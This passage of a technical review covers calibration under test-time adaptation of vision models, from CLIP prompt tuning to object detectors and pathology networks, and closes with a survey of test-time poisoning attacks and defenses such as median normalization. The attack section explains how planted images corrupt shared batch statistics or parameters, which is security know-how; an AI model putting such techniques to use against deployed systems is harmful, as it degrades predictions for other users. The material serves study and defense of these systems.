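In the three-class image example from the discussion of Tent, the original scores were 2, 1 and 0, and one entropy step raised confidence from 0.665 to 0.752 and lowered entropy from 0.832 to 0.705. ZAEC would divide the new scores by about 1.28, restoring the entropy to 0.832 and lowering confidence to 0.675. A clinic that refers cases below 0.7 would then again send this one to a doctor. Confidence doesn't return exactly to 0.665 because the step also changed the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores.

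An older correction, SaLS, from *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024), rescales the adapted scores so that their highest and lowest values match those of the zero-shot prediction. In the same example, it lowers confidence to about 0.69. With a thousand classes, the lowest score belongs to a class with almost no probability, but it affects the correction as much as the highest score does. Jiang and colleagues found that SaLS almost exactly restored the range of TPT's scores, but ECE remained high.

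They tested ZAEC with five adaptation methods on 15 datasets. The table gives averages over the four ImageNet variants with ViT-B/16. DLAE adjusts the scores directly. The fitted temperature is a single value chosen on labeled source data.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, fitted temperature | ECE, SaLS | ECE, ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2% | 0.050 | – | – | – |
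| TPT | 59.8% | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| TDA | 58.5% | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| TPS | 63.2% | 0.285 | 0.141 | 0.251 | 0.082 |
| DPE | 63.9% | 0.224 | 0.108 | 0.181 | 0.067 |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 0.215 | 0.103 | 0.167 | 0.067 |

On the other 11 datasets, ZAEC also gave every method its lowest average ECE, between 0.038 and 0.074, compared with 0.043 for zero-shot CLIP. It mostly brings calibration back toward CLIP's original level rather than improving on it, but the adapted model keeps its higher accuracy. The one-sided rule made little difference on ImageNet and its four variants, where TPT's ECE was 0.052 with ZAEC and 0.053 when Jiang and colleagues matched the zero-shot entropy of every prediction.

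#### When the zero-shot confidence is wrong

ZAEC assumes that CLIP's uncertainty before adaptation was sound. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, zero-shot CLIP was underconfident at most levels of confidence. DPE raised CLIP's confidence and cut ECE from 0.051 to 0.017. ZAEC then removed that increase, and ECE rose to 0.054.

ZAEC worsened ECE in 12 of the 75 combinations of method and dataset, though Jiang and colleagues discuss this problem only for Caltech101. In all 12, the uncorrected ECE was already relatively low, at 0.063 or less.

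The assumption is also questionable when adaptation changes the answer. With two classes, suppose zero-shot CLIP predicts A with a confidence of 0.6 and the adapted model predicts B with 0.9. ZAEC keeps B but lowers its confidence to 0.6, the confidence that zero-shot CLIP had in A. If adaptation corrects many mistakes, this will tend to make the model underconfident.

Restoring only part of the entropy would be a compromise, but the right amount is hard to choose. On a dataset of textures and on ImageNet-V2, ECE fell steadily as Jiang and colleagues restored more of the entropy, and was lowest with full restoration. For DPE on Caltech101, leaving the predictions unchanged was better. An operator without labels cannot tell directly which case applies.

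The 15 datasets also contain no artificially corrupted images. Huang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 was 25.5% accurate on such images, compared with 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet. If CLIP's confidence falls less than its accuracy on corrupted images, ZAEC would restore an overconfident prediction.

### Calibration terms inside prompt tuning

Other researchers try to prevent overconfidence while the prompt is changing. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, compared 80 hand-written prompts and found that some with similar accuracy had very different calibration errors. They measured how widely each prompt spread the classes' text features, using the average distance of the features from their center:

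dispersion = (1/K) Σ ‖t_k − t̄‖,

where t_k is the text feature of class k, t̄ the average feature and K the number of classes. Among prompts with accuracy close to the best, greater dispersion went with lower ECE. The average correlation was −0.76 with ViT-B/16 and −0.70 with ResNet-50. Prompts such as "there are {class} objects" produced text features that clustered together whatever the class, and calibration was poor.

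C-TPT therefore subtracts a multiple of the text features' dispersion from TPT's loss, so the gradient step also pushes those features apart. On 11 datasets with ViT-B/16, ECE fell from 0.116 with TPT to 0.051 with C-TPT, while accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 64.8%. Yoon and colleagues also tried TPT with a single temperature fitted on labeled ImageNet images, but C-TPT had a lower average ECE without using labels.

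Two later methods measure separation differently. *O-TPT* (2025) pushes the text features toward right angles and reports a lower average ECE than C-TPT (0.042 versus 0.051). *A-TPT* (2025) enlarges the smallest angle between any two classes and reports better calibration than C-TPT or O-TPT. A right angle is a strict target because it places the sparrow class as far from the finch class as from the truck class. Jiang and colleagues describe *SoC* (2026) as an attempt to separate the classes while preserving their semantic relationships.

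Dispersion of the text features cannot fully explain calibration. In *D-TPT*, Han and Hwang (2025) noticed that a few dimensions of these features disproportionately influence CLIP's predictions, and they penalized this concentration instead of spreading the classes apart. Dispersion stayed close to TPT's, but ECE on 11 datasets was 0.042, compared with 0.114 for TPT and 0.050 for C-TPT.

In Han and Hwang's geometric account, TPT moves the text feature of the leading class toward the image and pushes the others away, which widens the range of scores and raises confidence. C-TPT partly offsets this by raising the similarity of several leading classes at once, but it can also push distant classes further away. Han and Hwang say a complete theory is still missing.

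### Optimizing one prediction and reporting another

C-TPT, O-TPT and A-TPT all keep TPT's entropy loss and add a term to counteract it. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* that the loss itself is the problem. TPT lowers the entropy of the average prediction over augmented views but takes its answer and confidence from the original image. The two predicted classes differed for 20.9% of images, so in those cases TPT made CLIP more certain of a class that it did not report.

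TPT lowered entropy almost as much when the answer was wrong (by 0.44 on average) as when it was right (0.50). On the texture dataset, its mean confidence in wrong answers was 0.61.

Choi and colleagues instead minimize KL(p_aug ‖ p), where p is the prediction for the original image and p_aug is the average prediction over all the views. If the predictions differ between views, p_aug is spread out, and matching p to it keeps the confidence low. Before averaging, they scale each view's prediction with a temperature of 10 − 9.9 × confidence. A view with a confidence of 0.5 gets a temperature of about 5, and only predictions with a confidence above 0.91 become sharper.

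With this loss, the augmented and original predictions disagreed on only 4.2% of images. Entropy fell by 0.25 for correct answers and rose by 0.14 for incorrect ones. Mean confidence in wrong answers on the texture dataset fell to 0.36. The table compares this loss with the other remedies on the four ImageNet variants. The ZAEC row comes from Jiang and colleagues' separate runs, so small differences between it and the other rows are weak evidence that one method is better.

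| Method, ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.18% | 0.050 |
| TPT | 59.95% | 0.120 |
| C-TPT | 59.55% | 0.058 |
| O-TPT | 57.82% | 0.049 |
| TPT with ZAEC | 59.80% | 0.056 |
| Choi and colleagues' loss | 59.64% | 0.036 |

O-TPT kept only 0.6 points of TPT's 2.8-point gain in accuracy, so much of its good calibration here may come from staying close to zero-shot CLIP. C-TPT's accuracy is uncertain. Huang and colleagues measured it at 55.6% on the same four datasets, which is lower than zero-shot CLIP, although their figure for TPT agreed with the table.

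Calibration also depends on the starting prompt. When Choi and colleagues began with a prompt learned from labeled ImageNet images, ECE on ten specialised datasets was 0.184 for TPT, 0.100 for C-TPT, 0.079 for O-TPT and 0.046 for their own loss. Their results are the strongest among the prompt-tuning remedies, but they were measured mainly by ECE, without the Brier score or NLL, and Choi and colleagues have not yet tested how sensitive the method is to its temperature limits. ZAEC calibrates TPT less accurately but also works with caches and other methods that have no prompt to tune.

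### Leaving some images alone

If adaptation rarely corrects an answer, one option is to skip it. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ZAEC, found in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* that TPT corrected a wrong answer on fewer than 10% of images in ImageNet and in a satellite dataset. On the other images, the answer stayed right, stayed wrong or went from right to wrong.

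CAS runs zero-shot CLIP on augmented views of the image and keeps the views with low-entropy predictions, as TPT does. It then measures how closely CLIP's predictions for these views agree with its prediction for the original image. If agreement is high, CAS returns the zero-shot prediction without tuning the prompt. Skipping tuning for 85% of ImageNet images cut the running time from 7.76 hours to 2.55, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.88% to 69.03%.

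Every skipped image keeps its zero-shot confidence, so skipping should reduce the sharpening. But the choice of which images to skip made little difference to calibration. The researchers averaged ECE over different skipping rates, giving more weight to lower rates. On ImageNet and its variants, TPT's average was 0.086 with CAS and 0.088 with random skipping. CAS may gain so little over random skipping because it skips images on which CLIP is already very confident, and an entropy step can raise confidence only slightly on those images.

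## Object detectors on the road and pathology slides

The methods covered so far adapt networks that give one label to a whole image. An object detector in a car finds an unknown number of vehicles, signs and pedestrians, and outputs a class, a confidence and a rectangular box for each. The car's tracking and planning software may rely on these confidences, but there is much less evidence on how adaptation affects them than there is for image classifiers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under distribution shift, describes test-time adaptation as "barely explored in detection" and lists preserving calibration among the open problems.

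### When a detection is correct

A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so researchers measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose both boxes are 10 pixels square and the predicted box is 2 pixels too far to the left. They share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold. With the right class, this one would pass at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.75.

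Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, defined calibration on this basis. They compared confidence with precision, the share of detections that are correct. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the ECE computed over detections, with precision in place of accuracy:

D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |precision_b − confidence_b|.

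The simplest version sorts detections by confidence alone. Other versions also sort them by the position and size of the box, since calibration can depend on both. In one detector, the error grew toward the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears. The main disadvantage of these versions, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), is that they need very many bins. Küppers and colleagues warn against comparing scores computed with different bins.

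The IoU threshold matters even more. Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on photographs of everyday objects. The same detector had a D-ECE of 0.192 at an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 0.325 at 0.75.

Evaluators also discard detections below some confidence, commonly 0.3. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that of five detectors, the one with the worst D-ECE at a cutoff of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. They also object that D-ECE ignores how well a box fits once it passes the IoU threshold, and propose comparing confidence with the average IoU instead.

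The confidence cutoff is a particular problem for adaptation, which can move detections across it. For example, a detector might make 60 detections at confidence 0.9, of which 54 are correct, and 40 at confidence 0.4, of which 8 are correct. Its D-ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If adaptation lowers the confidence of those 40 to 0.25, they fall below the cutoff and D-ECE drops to zero, but the detector now misses eight objects it had found. Entropy minimization could have this effect because it pushes yes-or-no scores that are below 0.5 toward zero. D-ECE ignores missed objects, which *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) describes as potentially critical for safety. A lower D-ECE after adaptation is therefore an improvement only if the detector still finds as many objects as before.

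### Adapting a detector with 64 images

Sinha, Gehler and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of D-ECE after adaptation in *TeST*. They adapted a Faster R-CNN to four changes of driving scene, using 64 unlabeled images for each. Sim10k contains computer-rendered scenes. The other datasets contain real street photographs from different places, and Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to Cityscapes.

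| Shift | TTT | Tent | TeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k to Cityscapes | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.090 |
| Cityscapes to KITTI | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes to BDD100k | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.083 |

TTT, or test-time training, adapts a network by having it predict how each test image has been rotated. TeST, the team's own method, starts with two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. It first trains the teacher to produce similar features for mildly and heavily distorted versions of the same image, then trains the student to match the teacher's boxes and class probabilities, with a small entropy term added. Each stage passes over the 64 images ten times, so TeST is closer to a short round of retraining than to adaptation on a live stream.

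TeST had the lowest D-ECE on every shift and Tent the highest. But Sinha and colleagues did not report the D-ECE of the unadapted detector, so we can compare the three methods with each other but can't tell whether Tent improved or harmed the detector's calibration.

Figures from other studies can't replace the missing ones. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on Sim10k was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, which suggests there was room for improvement on the first shift. But it computed ordinary ECE with ten bins, and Sinha and colleagues state neither their bins nor their thresholds.

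The reason for TeST's lead is also uncertain. Its student minimizes entropy too, so the entropy loss alone does not explain Tent's higher error. TeST may have done better because its student learns from the teacher's full class probabilities, which can reflect uncertainty. TeST also detected objects more accurately than the other two methods, which may by itself have reduced overconfidence. TTT did not start from the same network, because it requires its own form of training before deployment.

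According to *Continual Adaptation* (2025), most adaptive detectors now use a teacher and a student. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the other main approach as matching the feature statistics of new images to those of earlier images. TeST's low D-ECE may not extend to the newer teacher-student methods, which usually filter the teacher's boxes before training on them. If training then treats every remaining box as certain, the student becomes more confident than the teacher.

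### Lidar and infrared

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and gives a detector a three-dimensional cloud of points. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of a lidar detector and a camera detector that locate objects in three dimensions. They did not adapt either detector, so their figures show how much a shift alone harms calibration. A detection counted as correct if its center was close enough to the true center. The results on corrupted data are averages over ten kinds of corruption at three severities.

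| Detector and data | D-ECE, uncorrected | D-ECE, fixed correction | D-ECE, density-aware correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 0.086 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Camera, corrupted | 0.130 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| Lidar, ordinary | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 0.225 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

The fixed correction is isotonic regression. It uses labeled data to learn, for each class, a rising curve that maps confidence to observed precision. The density-aware version also estimates how closely an object's features resemble those of correct detections in training and uses this to adjust the confidence.

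Corruption raised the uncorrected calibration error by about half for both sensors, much as it does for image classifiers. It also made the fixed correction less effective, although the corrected detectors remained much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. Taking density into account helped only slightly when each class had its own curve, but when all classes shared one curve, it cut the lidar detector's D-ECE on corrupted data from 0.157 to 0.100.

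A fixed correction can also make calibration worse. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression for a detector of everyday objects, using labeled images from the detector's own dataset lowered D-ECE from 0.128 to 0.013, but using images from another dataset raised it to 0.142. Adaptation adds another mismatch, because a curve fitted before deployment is based on the source model's scores, and the adapted model produces different ones.

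Research on adapting lidar models has focused on accuracy. *No Adaptation Without Observation* (2026) adapts a network that labels every lidar point and evaluates the accuracy and stability of the labels. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured calibration but did not use adaptation, so neither study shows whether an adapted lidar model is overconfident.

Infrared studies, by contrast, report calibration for detectors that stay fixed after training. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) uses ECE as a main measure for detecting people in infrared images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that IoU itself fails for infrared images from drones, where a person may be only a few pixels across. For example, if a box 40 pixels square is off by one pixel both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is still 0.91. For a box 4 pixels square, the same error gives an IoU of 0.39,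 and the detection counts as wrong at any usual threshold. Adapting such a detector could therefore change its D-ECE considerably by moving boxes a single pixel, even if every confidence stayed the same.

### Labeling every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* tested adaptation on a network trained on Cityscapes. The network processed street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and repeated the sequence ten times without a reset. Performance was scored by mean IoU, which measures how much the predicted and true regions of each class overlap.

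The unadapted network scored a mean IoU of 56.7%. Tent began at about the same level but fell to about 49% by the tenth round, and at night it fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Recomputing the batch statistics gave an average of only 52.0%. The decline under Tent resembles that of image classifiers on long streams. The study reports ECE for its image classifiers but not for these street scenes, so it does not show whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

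*From Question to Exploration* (2023) found that class imbalance severely limits adaptation in segmentation, even when the network's own labels for the new images are mostly right. Class imbalance would also distort a calibration measurement, because an ECE pooled over all pixels mostly reflects roads, buildings and sky. If pedestrians fill 1% of the pixels and the network is 50 percentage points overconfident about them, they add at most 0.005 to the ECE. Calculating the ECE separately for each class would reveal this overconfidence.

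Some MRI researchers adjust the confidences for each image without changing the segmentation network. *CARD* (2026) describes one such method, which predicts a temperature for every pixel from the image, the network's scores and how those scores vary when the image's brightness or contrast changes. The method learns from the original data how these signals relate to errors. *CARD* notes that this relation may not hold for scans taken under other conditions.

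### Sixteen methods on pathology slides

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so slides from a new hospital often differ from those a network was trained on. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 adaptation methods and an unadapted baseline on two datasets of small image patches. Camelyon17 contains normal and tumor tissue from lymph nodes at five hospitals, and NCT-CRC-HE contains nine types of colorectal tissue. The study used two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and Phikon-v2, a large model pretrained on pathology images, in a total of 2,958 runs.

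They measured accuracy by AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen tumor patch a higher tumor score than a randomly chosen normal patch. They also compared visual explanations (heat maps of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction) before and after adaptation. A stability of 1 means the map did not change. The table gives average changes from the unadapted model.

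| Method | Change in AUC | Change in ECE | Explanation stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 |
| LAME | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 |
| ROID | −0.039 | +0.020 | 0.924 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 |
| CoTTA | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The other ten methods changed average AUC and ECE by at most 0.002. No method raised AUC by more than 0.001, so adaptation barely helped on average.

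These averages can conceal large changes in individual networks. Recomputing batch statistics left the explanations of the three transformer-based models unchanged, presumably because those models have no batch normalization layers to update. If so, the whole average increase in ECE came from the two convolutional networks, which account for about half the runs, and their ECE rose by about 0.02. The same step usually lowers ECE on artificially corrupted photographs. Tent can also fail despite its average change of zero. In the tests by Nielen and colleagues, prediction bias made it miss every tumor at one hospital.

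T3A and LAME worsened calibration without changing the explanations. Both keep the network's features and change only how they turn those features into predictions. LAME adjusts the probabilities so that images with similar features get similar labels. Heat maps that depend on the unchanged network therefore stay the same, so a pathologist who checked them would see no sign that the confidences had become less reliable. CoTTA changed the explanations but left average calibration unchanged.

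Bahumanya and colleagues counted a run as a silent calibration failure if AUC changed by less than 0.02 but ECE rose by more than 0.05. They found 54 such runs, 31 with LAME, 20 with T3A and 3 with other methods. Each method ran 174 times, so LAME failed this way in 18% of its runs. Some of these failures may not have been silent in practice, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patches. If adaptation raised every patch's tumor score equally, AUC would stay the same even if the model then labeled many more patches as tumor, but that change would show up in ordinary accuracy.

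The experiments used isolated patches, whereas a diagnosis depends on the whole slide, and no pathologists took part. Bahumanya and colleagues recommend reporting calibration and explanation stability alongside AUC or a similar measure. They also ask researchers to state which parameters the method updates, the batch size, the number of steps and when the model resets, and to flag runs in which accuracy holds steady while calibration or the explanations change. They recommend giving ECE or reliability curves both before and after adaptation, but their own results give only the change in ECE. An increase of 0.027 would more than double the ECE of a model that started at 0.02 but would hardly matter for one that started at 0.20.

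## Inputs planted by an opponent

An adapting network changes in response to every image it receives. When many people send images to the same network, an opponent can therefore plant some that worsen its predictions on other people's ordinary images. Researchers call this test-time poisoning. Someone can also alter a photograph so that a fixed network misclassifies it, but the alteration affects only that photograph.

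### Two routes from one input to another

The first route is through the batch statistics. Every image in a batch contributes to the mean and variance used to normalize the others, so a planted image affects the other images immediately.

Suppose one channel of the network has the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for seven benign images. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation 0.76, so normalization maps 1, 2 and 3 to −1.32, 0 and +1.32. An opponent now adds an image with a value of 50. The median stays at 2, but the mean rises to 8 and the standard deviation to 15.9, so normalization maps 1, 2 and 3 to −0.44, −0.38 and −0.31. These are all negative and so close together that later layers can hardly distinguish the seven images.

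The second route is through the learned parameters, and it affects later batches. In the road example used to explain Tent, the network adds one shared shift to every patch's score for paint minus asphalt. If an opponent's batch contains two patches with scores of 1.5, a gradient step of size 1 to reduce their summed entropy raises the shift by about 0.45. A patch of asphalt in the next batch that would have scored −0.3 now scores +0.15, so the network labels it as paint even though that batch contains no planted image.

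If a method keeps a running average of the batch statistics, an opponent using the first route can also affect later batches. Single-image methods such as TPT offer neither route, but a cache like TDA's should provide one, because stored images affect later scores.

### What the opponent knows and controls

Estimates of the danger depend heavily on how much access the opponent is assumed to have. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) considered someone like a malicious insider, who can read both the model and the incoming batch. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) considered an outsider who does not receive the model's predictions in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*.

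Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected to assumptions in both studies. They argued that a cloud service would not normally reveal its current parameters or other customers' images, and that an opponent could not count on sending every planted image before adaptation begins. The last objection only partly applies to Cong and colleagues, who also mixed planted and ordinary images in one stream. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, kept most of these restrictions on the opponent but gave it a narrower aim.

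| Study | Model parameters known | Other people's images | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | current | visible | planted images may look like anything |
| Cong and colleagues | none | hidden | opponent knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training set |
| Su and colleagues | original only | hidden | opponent supplies half of all inputs and receives predictions for them |
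| Nguyen and Nguyen | original only | hidden | planted images share a batch with the images under attack |

It is reasonable to assume that an opponent knows the original parameters, since many services start from a public model. In one comparison by Su and colleagues, knowing them was nearly as useful as knowing the current parameters. An opponent who maintained an imitation of the adapting model raised Tent's error to 73.9%, while one with access to the real model raised it to 73.6%.

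### Harm through shared statistics

Wu and colleagues designed their planted images to exploit only the batch statistics. In most experiments, they tried to make the network assign a chosen wrong label to one chosen benign image. Each batch held 200 images with corruptions of medium severity. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against a network that recomputes its statistics but updates no parameters.

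| Planted images per batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | – | – | 80.8% |
| 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 46.8% | 99.5% |
| 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 100% | – |

Tent's gradient steps offered little protection against the attack, which succeeded 98.7% of the time with ten planted images on ImageNet-C. When the opponent also tried to preserve predictions on the other images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in more than 75% of batches. Accuracy on the other images fell by only about 2 points, so an operator who checked overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

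Another version of the attack was designed to make the model misclassify every benign image. When 10% of the images in each ImageNet-C batch were planted, the error on the remaining images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% for recomputed statistics and from 45.5% to 75.0% for Tent.

Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch normalization layers are easier to attack, but the evidence that the number of layers alone explains vulnerability is weak. VGG-19, with 16 such layers, was somewhat harder to attack than a ResNet-26 with 28, but a Wide ResNet with 25 was slightly more vulnerable than the ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C.

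Segmentation of street scenes is vulnerable too. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) attacked a segmentation network by planting one image in each batch of three. The attack changed the label of a chosen pixel in a benign image 69% of the time. A separate attack on all pixels in the benign images lowered mean IoU from 25.4% to 17.1%.

### Harm through updated parameters

Cong and colleagues' experiments on Tent isolate the second route because they measured accuracy on batches without planted images. After 40 planted batches, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had lost 12.5 points of accuracy in fog and 15.2 points on images with reduced contrast. The effect was weaker than in the insider's attack and required 8,000 planted images. When planted images made up about a fifth of a mixed stream, Tent's accuracy fell by 11.6 points on reduced-contrast images and 2.9 points on clean images.

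DUA, a different method, takes no gradient steps. It updates a running average of the normalization statistics using altered copies of one image at a time. Ten planted images cut the accuracy of a network adapted with DUA from 76.2% to 41.8% on clean CIFAR-100 images.

The damage from these attacks was largely temporary. On images with severe glass blur, DUA reached 66.2% accuracy after 500 planted images followed by 500 ordinary ones, but only 44.4% when the planted images came last. Adapting to many ordinary images first did not protect the model. TTT gained 8.5 points from 5,000 ordinary images and then lost 22.6 points after 100 planted ones.

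Su and colleagues tested newer adaptation methods at severity 5. They spread batches of planted images through the stream, so most of the harm probably came from changes to the model's parameters. The table gives each method's error on benign images, first without an attack and then under the strongest attack they tried against it.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
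| No adaptation | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 47.3% | – |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

An opponent can thus deliberately cause collapse, meaning accuracy below that of the source model. Attacks did this to Tent and, narrowly, EATA on CIFAR-10-C, and to EATA and SAR on CIFAR-100-C. Tent had already collapsed on CIFAR-100-C without any attack. One of the older attacks cut its error there from 60.3% to 33.9%, perhaps because the planted images interrupted the drift already under way.

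The paper concludes that earlier work may have overstated the risk, because older attacks did much less harm when modified to fit the stricter rules. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack by Wu and colleagues raised Tent's error only to 26.0%, and the one by Cong and colleagues only to 33.8%. CoTTA and ROID also held up well against every attack. But the paper's new attacks defeated Tent completely, so the lower risk applies to particular methods and not to adaptation in general.

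Some of the new assumptions are also unrealistic. Few opponents could supply half of a busy service's inputs, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which a person would easily notice.

### Collapse from unaltered images

An opponent may not need to alter images to make a model collapse. *R.I.P.*, a study of continual test-time adaptation, found that the choice of unaltered images can be enough. In the two-class experiment by Hoang and colleagues, a steady supply of wrong predictions was enough to merge the classes, which suggests how such a choice could cause collapse.

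Most of the runs that Amar and Lindenbaum measured on an unbalanced stream collapsed with no opponent involved. An opponent who could fill a stream with inputs from a few classes might create the same imbalance deliberately. A screen for tampered pixels would not detect this attack, and the operator could not easily distinguish it from a day of unusual but legitimate inputs.

### Attacking only marked images

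Forcing a whole class toward one label can be detected because that label suddenly becomes common. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore attacked only images that carry a mark, such as a sticker on a photographed object. The planted images make the adapting network give marked images a chosen label, while its predictions on unmarked images stay close to normal. The planted images affect the marked ones through shared batch statistics, so both must arrive in the same batch.

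When the mark was a faint wave pattern across the image, the attack succeeded with Tent on 89.6% of marked images on CIFAR-10-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. Without planted images, the mark produced the chosen label at most 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack barely changed the distribution of predicted labels. The KL divergence from the distribution without an attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for FCA, an earlier attack on whole classes.

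The attack does not concentrate predictions on a few classes, so counting the classes in use, one of the warning signs discussed under collapse, would not reveal it.

### What happens to calibration

The main results of these studies cover accuracy, error and attack success, but not ECE, the Brier score or NLL. Nguyen and Nguyen come closest, measuring how far an attack shifted the entropy distribution on images outside its target. They found a smaller shift than with FCA (0.23 versus 0.60 on CIFAR-10-C). This shift reflects how much the predictions' certainty changed, but not whether it still matched accuracy. The effects on calibration described here are therefore inferences.

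An attack on all benign predictions very likely causes overconfidence. In the ImageNet-C experiment with recomputed statistics, accuracy fell by 31 points, so mean confidence would also have to fall by 31 points to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy the same. Confidence could fall somewhat, because the benign values can end up much closer together, as in the example with the planted 50, which acts like a high temperature and tends to lower confidence. But there is no reason to expect that drop to match the loss of accuracy.

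Tent's loss worsens the problem because it rewards confidence regardless of how many predictions are wrong. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10-C, Tent classified only 26% of benign images correctly. If its mean confidence was still 0.7, its ECE was at least 0.44.

Attacks on chosen images could do serious harm without visibly changing ECE. Nguyen and Nguyen marked 5% of the images. If the attack succeeds on 90% of those, it makes at most 4.5% of all predictions wrong, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy grows by at most 4.5 points if confidence stays the same. But accuracy on the marked images would be at most 10%, so a confidence of 0.9 would exceed it by at least 80 points. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would let nearly all of these errors through.

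### Median statistics

MedBN, the defense proposed by Park and colleagues, replaces the mean in each normalization layer with the median. A single planted value can move a mean arbitrarily far, but a median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are planted.

The protection is incomplete because MedBN still computes the variance as a mean, using squared distances from the median. In the example above, the center stays at 2 but the standard deviation rises to 17.0, which squeezes the benign values 1, 2 and 3 to −0.06, 0 and +0.06. Dividing by the median distance from the median, which is 1, would restore them to −1, 0 and +1.

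Park and colleagues tried that fully robust version, but it raised the error on benign ImageNet-C data from 66.6% to 85.1%, which is worse than not adapting at all, so they kept the ordinary variance. The table compares recomputed batch statistics with MedBN at severity 5. Planted images made up 20% of each CIFAR batch and 10% of each ImageNet-C batch.

| Benchmark | Error, no attack | Error, attack on all images | Success, attack on one image |
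|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.9% → 15.2% | 31.0% → 22.3% | 83.9% → 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.1% → 40.8% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 91.8% → 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 66.6% → 69.6% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 97.8% → 0.4% |

The figure before each arrow uses the mean, and the figure after it uses the median. On data with no planted inputs, using the median worsens results slightly on the CIFAR sets and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C. The median protects less as the opponent plants more of the batch. With 40% of a CIFAR-10-C batch planted, the attack on one image succeeded 38.3% of the time even with the median.

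The opponent in these tests knew about the defense. Park and colleagues also designed an attack to evade it, but that attack succeeded only 7.5% of the time on a network adapted with Tent. This is weak evidence of safety, because even against ordinary batch normalization the attack succeeded only 31.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the standard attack.

Two years later, Nguyen and Nguyen reported about 80% success against MedBN on marked images. They argue that the median mainly makes it hard to work out which changes to an image would be effective, so images prepared against an ordinary copy of the network still work. The two studies used different networks and kinds of attack, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the later result shows that MedBN cannot be the only safeguard.

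### Mixing in source statistics

An opponent cannot alter the averages stored in training, so Wu and colleagues blended them with those of the batch:

mean used = τ · stored mean + (1 − τ) · batch mean,

and likewise for the variance. If the stored mean in the example is 2 and τ is 0.6, the planted value moves the mean to 4.4 instead of 8. On ImageNet-C, accuracy on honest data began to suffer only when τ exceeded 0.6.

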